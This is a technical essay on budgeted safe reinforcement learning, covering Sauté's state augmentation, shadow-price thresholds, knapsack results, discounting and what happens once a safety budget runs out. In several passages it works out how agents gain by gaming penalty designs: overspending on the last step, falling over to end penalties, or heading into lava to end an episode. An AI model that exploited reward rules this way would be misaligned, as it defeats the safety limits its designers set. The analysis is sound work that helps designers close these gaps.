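Suppose an agent with remaining budget z can choose between a safe action, which costs nothing, and a shortcut, which costs c and earns g more reward. Suppose also that both lead to the same next state s′. By the update rule, the agent has z/γ_s left after the safe action and (z − c)/γ_s after the shortcut. The Bellman equation then makes the shortcut at least as good as the safe action when

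g ≥ γ_r E[ V*(s′, z/γ_s) − V*(s′, (z − c)/γ_s) ]

The right-hand side is the future reward the agent gives up by having less budget. When c is one unit, this is the shadow price of the budget. The agent should therefore incur a cost when the gain exceeds the shadow price of the budget it uses.

A shortcut often also changes where the agent ends up. For example, a robot that crosses a hazard may reach its goal ten steps sooner. In that case, g has to include the extra future reward from the better position, calculated as if the crossing had used no budget.

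If the shortcut would use more than the remaining budget z, a strict limit imposes an infinite penalty. Sauté's penalty is large but finite, so an agent may sometimes take the shortcut anyway.

The shadow price depends on the state, the remaining budget and the time left, so it changes during an episode, unlike the multiplier λ of a Lagrangian method.

Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, prove this rule for an employer who interviews n candidates one at a time, may hire k of them, and must accept or reject each on the spot. The employer should hire a candidate whose ability is at least as great as the value they would expect to lose by having one fewer hire left. The quality of earlier hires doesn't affect this decision, just as an agent's past reward doesn't affect how it should use the rest of its budget.

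### Four shortcuts

Suppose an episode has four steps, and each step offers a shortcut that uses one unit of safety budget. The agent starts with one unit, so it can take only one shortcut. The gain from each shortcut is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the agent sees it before deciding whether to take the shortcut. There is no discounting.

The thresholds come from working backwards:

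1. At step 4, an unspent unit has no further use, so its price is 0. The agent takes any gain and earns 0.5 on average.
2. At step 3, the price is therefore 0.5. Half the time the gain is higher, and the agent takes it and earns 0.75 on average. Otherwise it waits and earns 0.5 on average at step 4. Overall, the unit is worth 0.625.
3. At step 2, the price is 0.625, and by the same reasoning the unit is worth 0.695.
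4. At step 1, the price is 0.695.

In general, if a unit is worth E with some number of steps left, it is worth (1 + E²)/2 with one more step. *A Stopping Game on Zero-Sum Sequences* (Dumitrescu and Sagdeev, 2024) gives the same formula for a problem Leo Moser posed in the 1950s, in which a player sees up to n random numbers in turn and may keep one. Its table also contains 0.500, 0.625 and 0.695. The value for 100 numbers is 0.981, so an agent with a hundred more shortcuts ahead should refuse any gain below 0.981.

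The same method works for larger budgets. With three steps to go, two units are worth 1.195 and one unit is worth 0.695, so an agent that starts with two units has a first threshold of 0.5. The table gives the lowest gain the agent should accept in each situation.

| Budget left | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.695 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 units | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
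| 3 units | 0.305 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold falls as the episode goes on and rises as the budget shrinks. If an agent with two units of budget takes the first shortcut, its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and if it refuses, its threshold falls to 0.375. Once it has at least as many units as steps left, it takes every shortcut it is offered.

One unit is worth 0.742 at the start of the episode. A second adds 0.579, a third 0.421 and a fourth 0.258. The agent loses little by not knowing the future. Someone who sees every draw in advance, usually called a "prophet" in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026) and similar work, would earn 0.8 with one unit.

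A Lagrangian agent with an average limit of 1 would use a threshold of 0.75 at every step. It would earn more, 0.875 on average, but go over budget in 26 per cent of episodes.

### Why average cost can hide the rule

In this example, the average cost is highest at the first step, even though the agent is most selective then. An agent that still has its one unit spends it with probability 0.305 at step 1, 0.375 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3 and 1 at step 4. But it can spend the unit only once, so fewer episodes have a unit left at each later step, and the average cost per step is 0.305, 0.261, 0.217 and 0.217.

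With two units, the average cost is exactly 0.5 at every step. An agent that tossed a coin at each step, ignoring both its budget and the gains, would have the same average. To detect the rule, a researcher would therefore have to compare steps at the same time and in the same state but with different values of z.

In the Sauté paper, Sootla and colleagues plot cost over the course of training and the total cost of finished episodes, but their graphs don't show when the agent spends its budget within an episode.

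### Spending at the end

The zeros in the last column may worry a designer. In 22 per cent of episodes, the agent reaches the last step with its unit unused and takes whatever gain is available. In about 2 per cent of all episodes, that gain is below 0.1, so the agent does a full unit of harm for almost nothing. The budget permits this because it limits total harm but gives the agent no reason to stay below the limit.

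A designer who objects to this can give unspent budget a value. *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Kleywegt and Papastavrou, 1998) includes such a "terminal value" in its model of filling a limited capacity with items that arrive over time. If an unspent unit is worth 0.3 at the end of the four-step example, the thresholds become 0.710, 0.649, 0.545 and 0.3. The first threshold hardly changes, but the agent no longer accepts trivial gains at the last step, and it finishes 7.5 per cent of episodes with its unit unspent. Without discounting, this is equivalent to subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each unit of budget used, so it in effect combines a fixed Lagrangian penalty with a strict budget.

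The agent also needs to know how close the episode is to ending. If it sees its budget but not the time, it has to use one threshold for the whole episode. The best such threshold is about 0.53, with which the agent earns 0.705 instead of 0.742 and leaves the unit unspent in 8 per cent of episodes. Sauté adds z to the observation but not the time, so its policies can learn to spend at the end only if something in the observation indicates how late it is. One candidate is z itself, which never rises when γ_s is 1 and so tends to be low late in an episode.

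### How discounting shifts the timing

The effects of discounting follow from the definitions of γ_r and γ_s, and nobody had to measure them.

A reward discount makes waiting less attractive. With γ_r = 0.9 and one unit of budget, the first three thresholds fall from 0.695, 0.625 and 0.5 to 0.582, 0.541 and 0.45, and the fourth stays at 0. The agent takes the first shortcut in 42 per cent of episodes, up from 30 per cent.

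A cost discount makes waiting more attractive because the remaining budget grows while the agent incurs no cost. At γ_s = 0.9, an unspent unit grows to 1/0.9⁷ = 2.09 after seven steps, which is enough for two shortcuts. In the four-step example, however, the unit grows to only 1.37 by the last step, which is too little for a second shortcut, so the thresholds stay the same.

The two discounts are easiest to compare when every step offers the same opportunity. Suppose the agent can always earn ρ per unit of cost and can choose how much cost to incur. One unit of the original budget pays for a cost of 1/γ_s^t at step t, and the reward then counts γ_r^t as much as it would at the start. So one unit of the original budget is worth

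ρ × (γ_r / γ_s)^t

if the agent spends it at step t. If γ_r is smaller than γ_s, this value shrinks with time and the agent should spend early. If γ_r is larger, it should spend late. If the two are equal, the timing makes no difference.

The choice can greatly affect safety. Suppose B = 5, γ_s = 0.9, the episode never ends, and the agent can incur a cost of at most 1 per step.

- With γ_r = 0.8, the best policy incurs a cost of 1 at each of the first six steps and 0.59 at the seventh. Its budget is then gone, and its undiscounted cost is 6.59 for the whole episode.
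- With γ_r = 0.99, the best policy incurs no cost for six steps, which lets z grow to 9.41. It incurs 0.41 at the seventh step and 1 at every step after that, forever. Its remaining budget stays at 10, and its undiscounted cost grows without limit.

Both policies spend the same discounted budget. A designer who raises γ_r only to make the agent more patient could turn a short burst of harm into permanent harm.

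In Sauté's experiments, γ_s was 1 and the default γ_r was 0.99, so the agent should prefer earlier opportunities to equally good later ones. This preference is weak over a few steps but considerable over a whole episode. On the double pendulum, the budget allows the pole to stay upright for 80 of the 200 steps. When valued from the start of the episode, rewards in the first 80 steps count more than three times as much as the same rewards in the last 80. If the pole could lean away from the costly zone equally well at any time, the best policy would be to stay upright first and lean later.

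In real tasks, opportunities to spend the budget are rarely equal, and the differences between them can outweigh the discount. For example, if the only hazard is halfway to the goal, the robot incurs its cost there regardless of the discounts.

### What the knapsack literature proves

The four-step example is a small case of the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem, which operations researchers have studied since at least the 1990s. In Kleywegt and Papastavrou's version, items arrive at random times, and the decision-maker learns each one's size and reward only on arrival. As in the three-item knapsack, size corresponds to cost and capacity to budget. They had freight companies, investors and sellers of assets in mind, and they derive optimal policies for items of equal size. *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, a 2022 paper on rules of this kind, describes their work as one of the first studies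 of the hiring problem with several positions.

Lu (2018), in *Heuristic Policies for Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Time-Varying Random Demand*, sets out the general pattern. If every item has the same size, and the rewards are independent and follow the same distribution throughout, then:

- with the same time left, the threshold is at least as high when less capacity remains;
- with the same capacity left, the threshold never rises as time passes;
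- after the decision-maker accepts an item, the next threshold is at least as high as the last one.

The third result combines the effects of a smaller budget and a shorter future, and shows that the smaller budget has the larger effect. Lu's inequality is correct, but he reverses it in words when he writes that a price worth accepting now is still worth accepting in the next period with one unit less. In the four-step example, however, a gain of 0.55 is worth taking at step 1 with two units left, but not at step 2 with one.

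Without the assumption of equal sizes, an agent with less budget can be more willing to spend it, the opposite of the pattern in the four-step example. Suppose the current shortcut uses 1 unit of budget and gains 0.3, and the next and last one will use 2 units and gain 1. An agent with two units should refuse the first shortcut and save its budget for the second. An agent with one unit can't take the second anyway, so it should take the first.

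The rule still holds, since the shadow price of the first unit is 1 with two units left and 0 with one. But the price no longer rises steadily as the budget shrinks. Dizdar, Gershkov and Moldovanu (2009), in *Revenue Maximization in the Dynamic Knapsack Problem*, cite earlier examples of the same failure, and Lu finds it in a simple simulation with two prices and order sizes from 1 to 4. *The Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Deadlines* also reports that optimal rules can be counterintuitive, but shows that they match intuition if the distribution of sizes is concave, which roughly means that smaller sizes are at least as common as larger ones.

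Safety costs often differ in size, so a designer can't assume that an agent will always follow the usual pattern of becoming more careful as its budget runs down. That pattern is more likely when the agent can choose how much cost to incur, for example by moving slightly further into a costly zone. If opportunities at different steps are independent and each extra unit of cost brings less reward than the one before, the shadow price again rises as the budget shrinks.

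*Logarithmic regret in the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem with equal rewards* (2018) covers the reverse case, where every item has the same reward but the sizes vary. The decision-maker should accept items below some size. The paper recomputes this cutoff at each step by solving a simpler planning problem with the remaining capacity. For example, suppose an agent has 1.25 units of budget left for ten steps, and each opportunity's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent accepts costs below 0.5, it expects to take half the opportunities at an average cost of 0.25, which uses 1.25 units in total. If it spends faster than expected, the next cutoff will be lower.

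### A simple rule that comes close

Arlotto and Gurvich show that an employer can do nearly as well as the optimal policy by looking only at the ratio of hires left to candidates left. Under the same rule in the four-step example, an agent with one unit and four steps left accepts only the best quarter of its opportunities, which are those with gains above 0.75. The table compares this approximation with the exact thresholds.

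| Units left, steps left | Exact threshold | 1 minus the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 0.695 | 0.75 |
| 2, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, 4 | 0.305 | 0.25 |
| 1, 3 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 2, 3 | 0.375 | 0.333 |

An agent that starts with one unit of budget earns 0.740 with the approximate rule and 0.742 with the exact one. With two units, it earns 1.319 and 1.320, respectively.

Arlotto and Gurvich's own version assumes that ability takes a limited number of values, and changes its threshold when the ratio crosses certain levels. They compare it with an employer who sees all the candidates before choosing, and find that the expected loss stays below a fixed amount regardless of the number of candidates or the number of hires allowed.

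They also study policies that fix their acceptance probabilities in advance and respond to the remaining budget only by stopping when it is gone. These policies tend to accept too many candidates early and run out of budget too soon. Their loss grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of candidates, except when the number of hires is very small or very large compared with that number. Quadrupling the number of candidates therefore at least roughly doubles the loss. In the four-step example with two units, an agent that accepts every gain above 0.5 until its budget is gone earns 1.219, about 8 per cent less than the best policy.

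Small budgets are an exception because when there are clearly more top candidates than positions, the employer can wait for top candidates, and adjusting to the remaining budget adds little.

Adjusting also matters less, in relative terms, in long episodes with many small opportunities. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of opportunities, total reward does too, while the loss from a well-chosen fixed policy grows only with the square root of that number. Dizdar and colleagues similarly find that when a seller has limited capacity, prices that never change over time earn nearly as much as the optimal ones if capacity and time are both large.

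An agent in a long episode still needs z, because even the fixed policies stop when the budget is exhausted, and an agent that can't observe its budget at all can't determine when to stop.

### When the policy cannot see its budget

Suppose an agent in the four-step example has one unit of budget but sees neither its budget nor the time. A strict limit then forces it to refuse every shortcut, as in the two-step example.

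An agent that can't see its budget can take a few risks if the penalty for overspending is finite. If each episode that overspends loses 10 points, and the agent otherwise keeps its ordinary reward, the best policy for such an agent accepts only gains above about 0.97. It spends just 0.14 of its one-unit budget on average and earns about 0.14 before penalties, compared with 0.742 for an agent that sees its budget and the time.

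Sootla and colleagues found something similar when they removed z from the observation of a Sauté agent but kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent had a much lower cost without z than with it, but did its task significantly worse. They suggest that the policy "hedges its bets" by not using the whole budget.

Hiding z made little difference on the pendulum swing-up task. Sootla and colleagues explain that they started all the test episodes from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given time was similar in every episode. The policy could therefore do without seeing it. On the double pendulum, spending under the Lagrangian method varied widely with the starting position, so z probably carried more information there. Sootla and colleagues warn that the effect of adding z is easy to overlook. For example, a researcher who tested only on the swing-up task would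 conclude that the agent doesn't need to see its budget.

The double-pendulum result supports the claim that an agent needs to see z to use its budget well, but it doesn't show that the agent with z followed the shadow price. Hiding z also makes learning harder, because penalties then seem to arrive without warning, and poor learning might also have made the agent too cautious. The comparison covers one algorithm on two simulated tasks, and neither task shows how the agent divides its spending between early and late opportunities.

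### How much of the budget trained agents use

If more budget would bring more reward, the best policy should leave little of it unspent. In the test of different penalties on the double pendulum, Sauté agents used about 95 per cent of their budget on average. We would expect this result from an agent that follows the shadow price, but also from one that spends its budget as early as possible.

On other tasks, the agents left far more unspent. During training, the reacher arm used less than half its budget on average and the point robot about 1 per cent. The car robot spent similarly little, with an average cost of 0.22.

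A likely reason the two wheeled robots spent so little is that their budget was too small to be useful. With most other methods, the point robot's 90th-percentile cost was exactly 52. If driving through the hazard incurs roughly that cost, a budget of 20 is too small for a crossing. The agent has to go round, so most of its budget has a shadow price near zero, like the single unit of an agent whose only good shortcut requires two. The low spending may therefore be close to the best policy rather than excessive caution.

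The reacher is harder to explain. A learning agent tries actions partly at random, so it can't fully control its cost during training. It may need to leave some of its budget unspent to avoid the penalty, which would lower its average cost even if it had learned the value of its budget well.

### Do trained agents follow the rule?

All the thresholds above are for optimal policies. A neural network learns from rewards and penalties without being required to calculate a shadow price, and it might not behave as if it had, for several reasons.

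The shadow price is a small difference between two large values. Returns on the double pendulum average about 80, so if a network estimated each value to within 1 per cent, the difference between two estimates could be wrong by 1.6. A unit of budget allows only two upright steps, each with a reward of at most 1, so the error could be as large as the shadow price. Algorithms such as TRPO have to detect the same small effect among everything else that varies between episodes, even though they don't subtract the two values directly.

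The penalty also makes the value of a state drop sharply as z passes below zero. A network whose output varies smoothly with its inputs may spread this drop over a range of small positive budgets. The agent would then pass up worthwhile gains while it still had budget left.

Finally, z and time are correlated in the training data. With γ_s = 1, the agent usually sees a full budget early and a small one late. It could learn to treat a small z as a sign that the episode is nearly over and spend more freely, even when the budget runs low early in an episode and it should be stricter. Starting training episodes with random budgets, as Sootla and colleagues did for a different purpose, would help separate the two, as would giving the policy the time as an input.

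These problems may reduce the agent's reward only slightly. A policy with inexact thresholds can earn almost as much as the best one if it responds to its remaining budget in roughly the right way, and the simple ratio rule is an example. Arlotto and Gurvich add that wrong decisions do more damage early than late, and in their setting the ratio rule corrects itself most strongly early on.

For safety, though, the timing can matter even when the reward is almost the same. A high return and a total cost within budget don't show when harm will occur. A researcher could test the timing more directly by training an agent on a problem like the four-step example, where the correct thresholds are known, and recording the lowest gain it accepts at each step for each remaining budget. In a larger task, the researcher could vary z while holding the state and time fixed, and see whether the agent's choice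 changes. Sootla and colleagues' experiments include neither test, so they don't show whether their agents learned when to spend the budget as well as how much to spend.

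## What the agent does when the budget runs out

An agent that spends its budget well reaches zero near the end of the episode, if at all. Bad luck or a poor decision can bring it there much earlier, and any further cost takes it below zero. The agent should behave differently in these two situations. An exhausted agent, with exactly zero left, can still finish the episode without breaking the limit. An overspent agent has already broken the limit, and if costs are never negative, it cannot undo that later.

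### At exactly zero

Under an anytime constraint, an agent with z = 0 can continue the task but may take only actions that cannot incur any cost. In the knapsack problem, the agent skips every remaining item, and a delivery robot can keep earning reward on any route that avoids hazards. Discounting doesn't restore an exhausted budget. Dividing by γ_s makes a positive budget grow while the agent incurs no cost, but it leaves a budget of zero unchanged.

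Some states have no free action. Suppose a drone flies over a town and noise is the safety cost. Hovering, flying on and landing all make noise, so with z = 0 every action breaks the limit. McMahan and Zhu's planner gives this situation a value of minus infinity, so the best policy lands while it still has enough budget to do so. To stay within the limit after reaching z = 0, the drone would need a free action at every step until the episode ends. If it could glide silently for one step but not land silently, it would only delay the violation. In Castellano and colleagues' terms, an agent can safely reach z = 0 only in a state whose minimal budget is zero.

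The drone might still run out of budget in the air, for example because a worn motor is louder than the planner assumed. McMahan and Zhu's method doesn't specify an action in that case, because no actions are permitted and the policy covers only situations that permitted actions can lead to. The designer has to decide separately what the drone should do, and the quietest possible landing is an obvious choice.

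A Sauté agent whose safety budget has just reached zero still receives its ordinary reward, so it has a strong reason to avoid any further cost, which would end that reward. OmniSafe's version already penalises the agent at zero, so going over budget doesn't increase the penalty.

### Below zero with a flat penalty

Once z is negative, it stays negative, and Sauté gives the agent a reward of −n at every step. Discounting makes z more negative even when a step has no cost. With γ_s = 0.9, for example, z goes from −1 to −1.11.

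In an episode that never ends, the value of every overspent situation is therefore

V(s, z) = −n/(1 − γ_r) for every state s and every z < 0.

The value of an action is the penalty now plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

−n + γ_r × ( −n/(1 − γ_r) ) = −n/(1 − γ_r).

The result does not depend on what the agent does. With n = 200 and γ_r = 0.99, standing still and driving through every hazard are both worth −20,000, so the agent has no reason to cause further harm or to avoid it.

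This indifference holds only if the agent can't change how long the episode lasts. Many simulated walking tasks end when the robot falls over. In such a task, a robot that has overspent its budget can stop the penalties by falling, so when n is above zero, its best action is to fall as soon as possible. If the safety cost is meant to prevent falls, the penalty now encourages them.

A trained network won't behave exactly as this derivation describes. When all actions are equally good, any differences the learning algorithm measures between them are noise, and other influences determine what the policy does. SAC, for example, adds a bonus for acting randomly, so its ideal policy below zero would choose actions as evenly as possible. But the network uses the same weights on both sides of zero. Caution learned at small positive budgets may therefore carry over to negative ones, even though being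 careful no longer increases the reward.

The experiments don't show which of these happens, because Sootla and colleagues report the total cost of each episode, which doesn't separate harm before the limit from harm after it. The indifference result is therefore derived rather than observed, and how trained Sauté agents behave once their budget falls below zero is unknown.

The later benchmarks contain one indirect clue. On the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, Sauté's average cost was more than eight times the limit. This could mean that the agent stopped avoiding cost once it had exceeded its budget. But it is at least as likely that the agent never learned to respond to the limit, since PPO with no limit had a similar cost. A direct test would be easy because z is an input. A researcher could start a trained agent in the same state with z slightly above and slightly below zero, and compare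 how much cost it incurs over the next hundred steps.

### Ending the episode

An alternative to penalising an overspent agent is to stop it. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) add a final state that the agent enters as soon as its total cost exceeds B and can never leave. The agent also receives a termination reward r_e, which is normally negative. They argue that an ideal policy never exceeds the limit, so the agent does not need to learn what to do after exceeding it.

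They prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy in this process is also the best policy for the original problem with its limit. The proof covers deterministic tasks of fixed length, and it also shows how low r_e has to be. A policy that stays within budget earns the same in both versions. A policy that overspends keeps what it earned up to and including the step that breaks the limit, and then receives r_e. Let V_safe be the most that a policy can earn within budget, and V_over the most that an overspending policy can collect before the episode stops. Overspending is then worse whenever

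r_e < V_safe − V_over.

Ending episodes early can also save training time, since the agent collects no data from situations it should never be in. Sun and colleagues quantify this for deterministic tasks in which some states are unsafe and the agent can't leave them once it enters. With |S| states, of which |S_c| are unsafe, they show that the reward lost during learning, in the worst case, falls by a factor of at least

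|S| / ( |S| − |S_c| + 1 ).

If 60 of 100 states are unsafe, the factor is about 2.4. The comparison is biased toward early termination, because the worst case for the alternative comes from a problem whose limit is too loose to rule anything out.

The drawback is that the agent sees less of its environment. In a maze with lava, an agent that acts at random keeps dying near the starting point and rarely reaches the far side. Sun and colleagues add a recurrent network that summarises the last few states, actions and rewards, hoping that the policy will generalise better to places it has seldom visited. They build this on TD3, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. In mazes where the agent had 32 steps to reach a goal without touching lava, the success rates were as follows.

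| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CPO | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Early termination with recurrent TD3 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

They also trained three simulated walking robots with and without early termination after a fall. Neither TD3 nor its recurrent version learned to walk when trained without early termination.

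We can learn little from these successes about agents with a nonzero budget. In most of their experiments on tasks with a budget, Sun and colleagues set the budget to zero and end the episode at the first cost. On the Safety Gym tasks PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, the zero budget replaced budgets of 25 and 50. An agent with a budget of zero starts every episode with nothing left to spend, so it has no spending decisions to make.

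On the car task, Sun and colleagues compared this shortcut with an agent that had the full budget and could see how much was left. The agent with no budget had a lower cost, as expected, but it also earned more reward. The best policy for a budget of 50 can't earn less than the best policy for a budget of zero, because an agent with the larger budget can do everything the other can. The agent with no budget probably earned more because its simpler problem was easier to learn. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut fails in tasks that an agent can't complete without incurring some cost.

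### Ending the episode without a penalty

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies a version with no termination reward, called reinforcement learning with knapsack constraints. An episode ends after a fixed number of steps or when the total cost exceeds the budget, whichever comes first. The next episode starts with a full budget. The paper's examples are a video game that ends when the player's health reaches zero and a robot that stops when it runs out of energy.

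Their main result is about how fast the algorithm learns. The cost of an action depends only on the state and the action, and the budget update is subtraction, so the algorithm can learn once how costs are distributed and reuse that knowledge at every budget level. An algorithm that treated every combination of state and remaining budget as a separate situation would have to learn about each one from scratch. With a single budget of 100 whole units, reusing the knowledge reduces the bound on reward lost during learning by a factor of about 10, the square root of the number of levels. The algorithm needs less experience, but its computation still grows with the size of the budget and exponentially with the number of budgets.

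However, the bound measures lost reward, and reward is a poor guide to safety under this rule. McMahan and Zhu object that the agent keeps everything it earned before the violation, so it has an incentive to choose unsafe actions. The two-step example from the start shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the first step has used the whole budget. Taking the shortcut would bring the total to 2 and end the episode, but the episode was about to end anyway, and the agent still collects its 10. The best policy therefore takes the shortcut every time. It earns 10 on average instead of 5, and exceeds the budget in half of all episodes.

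Overspending does little harm when the budget is a battery's charge. A robot can't draw more energy than the battery holds, so it only fails to complete its last action, and the designer can withhold the reward for that action. Nothing physically stops a robot from exceeding a budget for collisions or radiation. The collision that exceeds the budget happens in full, and ending the episode afterwards is too late to prevent it.

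### Overspending on purpose

Suppose every safe step earns a reward of 1. The agent has one chance to overspend its safety budget, which earns 4 on that step and 0 from then on, either because the episode ends or because Sauté's penalty applies with n = 0.

With five steps left, the agent earns a reward of 5 by staying within budget and 4 by overspending. With four steps left the two choices earn the same reward, and with three left overspending earns 4 while staying within budget earns 3. The threat of losing future reward deters the agent less as fewer steps remain, because it has less reward left to lose.

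If the chance to overspend doesn't go away, the agent can do even better by waiting. With five steps left, it takes four safe steps and overspends on the last one, for a total of 8. It therefore breaks the limit at the end of every episode.

A penalty above zero helps only if it is applied early enough. Under the formula in the Sauté paper, penalties begin one step after the overspending step, so the agent still receives the reward of 4 for overspending. The table compares this formula with a rule that replaces the overspending step's reward with the penalty. As before, the agent has only one chance to overspend.

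| Steps left | Stay within budget | Overspend, then earn 0 | Overspend, then −1 per step | −1 per step from the overspending step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | −5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

With a delayed penalty of n = 1, overspending still earns more than staying safe when one or two steps are left. A larger n removes the incentive with two steps left, but no n removes it on the last step. Sootla and colleagues' theorems avoid this problem because they assume an episode that never ends. Even then, an agent that heavily discounts future reward may overspend when n is zero, because staying safe forever is worth 1/(1 − γ_r), which is less than 4 if γ_r is below 0.75.

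Applying the penalty to the overspending step solves the problem in this example. Even n = 0 is enough, because the agent then loses the 4 and earns nothing for overspending, while staying safe earns at least 1.

OmniSafe, a library written by other developers, uses this immediate rule in its published code for Sauté, but someone who programs the formula literally would get the delayed version. The two differ only in whether the code updates z before or after it sets the reward, so the difference is easy to miss in the code. It may also be hard to see in test results. On the double pendulum, a single step earns at most 1 out of a return of about 80, so an agent that had learned to overspend at the very end would score almost the same as one that hadn't.

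Sun and colleagues' algorithm lets the agent keep the reward for the overspending step but immediately adds r_e to it. In the example, any r_e below −3 makes overspending unattractive, however many steps remain and whether or not the agent can wait for its chance.

All of this assumes that safe steps earn positive reward. Many tasks instead give a negative reward for each step, to make the agent hurry. If each step earns −1, staying within budget for five more steps earns −5, while overspending at once earns −1 and ends the episode. Ending the episode is then enough reason to overspend, even without a shortcut. The immediate rule makes this worse if n is zero, because the agent then avoids even the −1.

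A flat penalty removes this incentive whenever n is above 1, regardless of how many steps are left, because it makes every overspent step worse than an ordinary one. A single termination reward has to outweigh all the remaining steps, so it must be below −4 with five steps left and below −199 with 200 left.

The lava maze of Sun and colleagues has this structure. Each step outside the goal gives a reward of −0.1, so an agent that hasn't yet found the goal receives −3.2 over a full episode. If it steps into the lava immediately, it receives −0.1 plus r_e. Unless r_e is below −3.1, such an agent learns from early experience to head for the lava.

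### A penalty that rises and can fall again

Neither a flat penalty nor an early ending distinguishes a small overspend from a large one. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) propose a penalty that does, in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. Their task never ends, and the limit applies to the average cost per step in the long run, which can again be called b. The agent starts with z = 0 and receives an allowance of b at every step:

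z_(t+1) = z_t + b − c_t.

A negative z means the agent has spent more than its allowance so far. (The paper gives z the opposite sign, so there a positive value means too much cost.) Unlike in Sauté, the agent can recover. With b = 0.1, a cost of 1 lowers z by 0.9, and nine steps without cost return z to its previous value.

The penalty depends on a function called the Huber potential. If x = −z is the size of the overspend, then

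Φ(x) = 0 if x ≤ 0
Φ(x) = Λx²/(2W) if 0 < x ≤ W
Φ(x) = Λ(x − W/2) if x > W

where Λ and W are positive constants. The curve starts flat, becomes steeper until x reaches W, and then continues as a straight line with slope Λ. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus Φ(x) − Φ(x′), where x′ is the overspend after the step. It loses reward when its overspend grows and gets reward back when its overspend shrinks.

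With Λ = 2 and W = 10, one more unit of overspend costs the following.

| Overspend before | Overspend after | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 6 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 11 | −2 |
| 50 | 51 | −2 |

An agent that is already over budget therefore still has a reason to avoid further harm, and that reason gets stronger as the overspend grows to W. It also has a reason to repair the damage, because reducing the overspend from 6 to 5 gives it a reward of 1.1. Over any period, the penalties and rewards cancel except at the ends, so the total penalty depends only on the final overspend. An agent that goes 6 units over budget and then returns to it has a total penalty of zero.

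Yu, Bae and Lee cap the slope because if the penalty per unit kept growing, as it would with a purely quadratic curve, the reward for a single step could become enormous and undermine their guarantees on learning. But the cap, Λ, has to be larger than the reward the agent can gain from each extra unit of cost. If each unit of cost brings 3 units of reward and Λ is 2, the agent gains by exceeding its budget indefinitely.

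Their algorithm learns in tasks with finitely many states, known rewards and costs, and some policy that stays below the limit by a known margin. They prove that with high probability both the lost reward and the total overspend grow no faster than the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Running four times as long roughly doubles the bound on the total overspend but halves the bound per step, so the average limit holds in the long run even though the total overspend may keep growing.

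Surplus also carries forward, and the potential is zero whenever z is positive. With b = 0.1, an agent that incurs no cost for 1,000 steps builds up a surplus of 100 and can then incur a cost of 1 per step for 111 steps without penalty. This may be acceptable for power consumption or average delay in a wireless network, but not for radiation doses, because a patient who receives no radiation for a year can't safely receive a year's worth in an afternoon.

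In an ordinary episode with a fixed budget and no allowance, the agent could not make up for going over budget, but the same potential would still penalize each further unit of harm. This penalty would enforce a strict limit poorly because it is only 0.1 for the first unit over budget in the example. An agent that can gain 3 extra reward by exceeding the budget by one unit would do so at any point in the episode.

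Jiang and colleagues' graded penalty avoids this weakness because it combines a large amount for crossing the limit with a further amount for each unit beyond it. Chow and colleagues' penalty also grows with each unit. As Sootla and colleagues describe it, the agent receives the penalty at the end of the episode, in proportion to how far its cost has exceeded the moving cutoff.

### Handing over to another policy

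A simulator can end the episode and reset the robot, but a real car that uses up its safety budget on a motorway still has to be driven. A designer could have a second policy ready whose only aim is to keep further safety cost as low as possible.

Several methods in safe reinforcement learning use a second policy for a different purpose. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) splits safe exploration into two steps. The first computes a return policy, which brings the agent back to where it started. The second finds the best way to explore subject to a limit on the risk of being unable to return. The return policy therefore restricts where the agent may explore, regardless of how much it has spent. In a simple grid world, the agent does not move east under the strictest limit, although it expects to learn much more there, but it does under a looser limit.

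In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, Yu, Xu and Zhang train one network to propose high-reward actions and a second to adjust them so that a violation is less likely. The second network runs at every step, not only when a budget runs out.

Sootla and colleagues mention two approaches in which a violation triggers a reset. In Turchetta and colleagues (2020), a teacher resets a student that breaks the safety constraints, and in Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), the agent learns to reset after a violation. These come closer to specifying what happens when the budget runs out, but they react to a broken constraint rather than an exhausted budget.

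Switching to a fallback policy based on the remaining budget would combine existing parts in a new way. A natural fallback is the cost-minimising policy behind Brahmanage and Kumar's safe sets, and Castellano and colleagues' minimal budget indicates when to switch. Waiting until z reaches zero would often be too late. The robot in the tunnel needs 4 units to get out, so a fallback that takes over with nothing left still incurs a cost of 4. To keep within the limit, the fallback has to take over before any action that could leave the robot with less than the minimal budget of the state it enters.

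If an unpredicted cost takes the remaining budget below zero anyway, the fallback policy still has a clear objective, because the lowest further cost is as well defined at z = −5 as at z = 5. A Sauté agent in the same position has no such objective. A good main policy rarely produces the emergencies the fallback is meant for, so the designer has to deliberately train the fallback in states where it might have to take over.

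## Language models that track a safety budget

A language model can use up a safety budget by writing harmful text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so producing a response is a step-by-step decision process, like controlling a robot, and a program can keep a running total of the harm in the text.

### A response as a decision process

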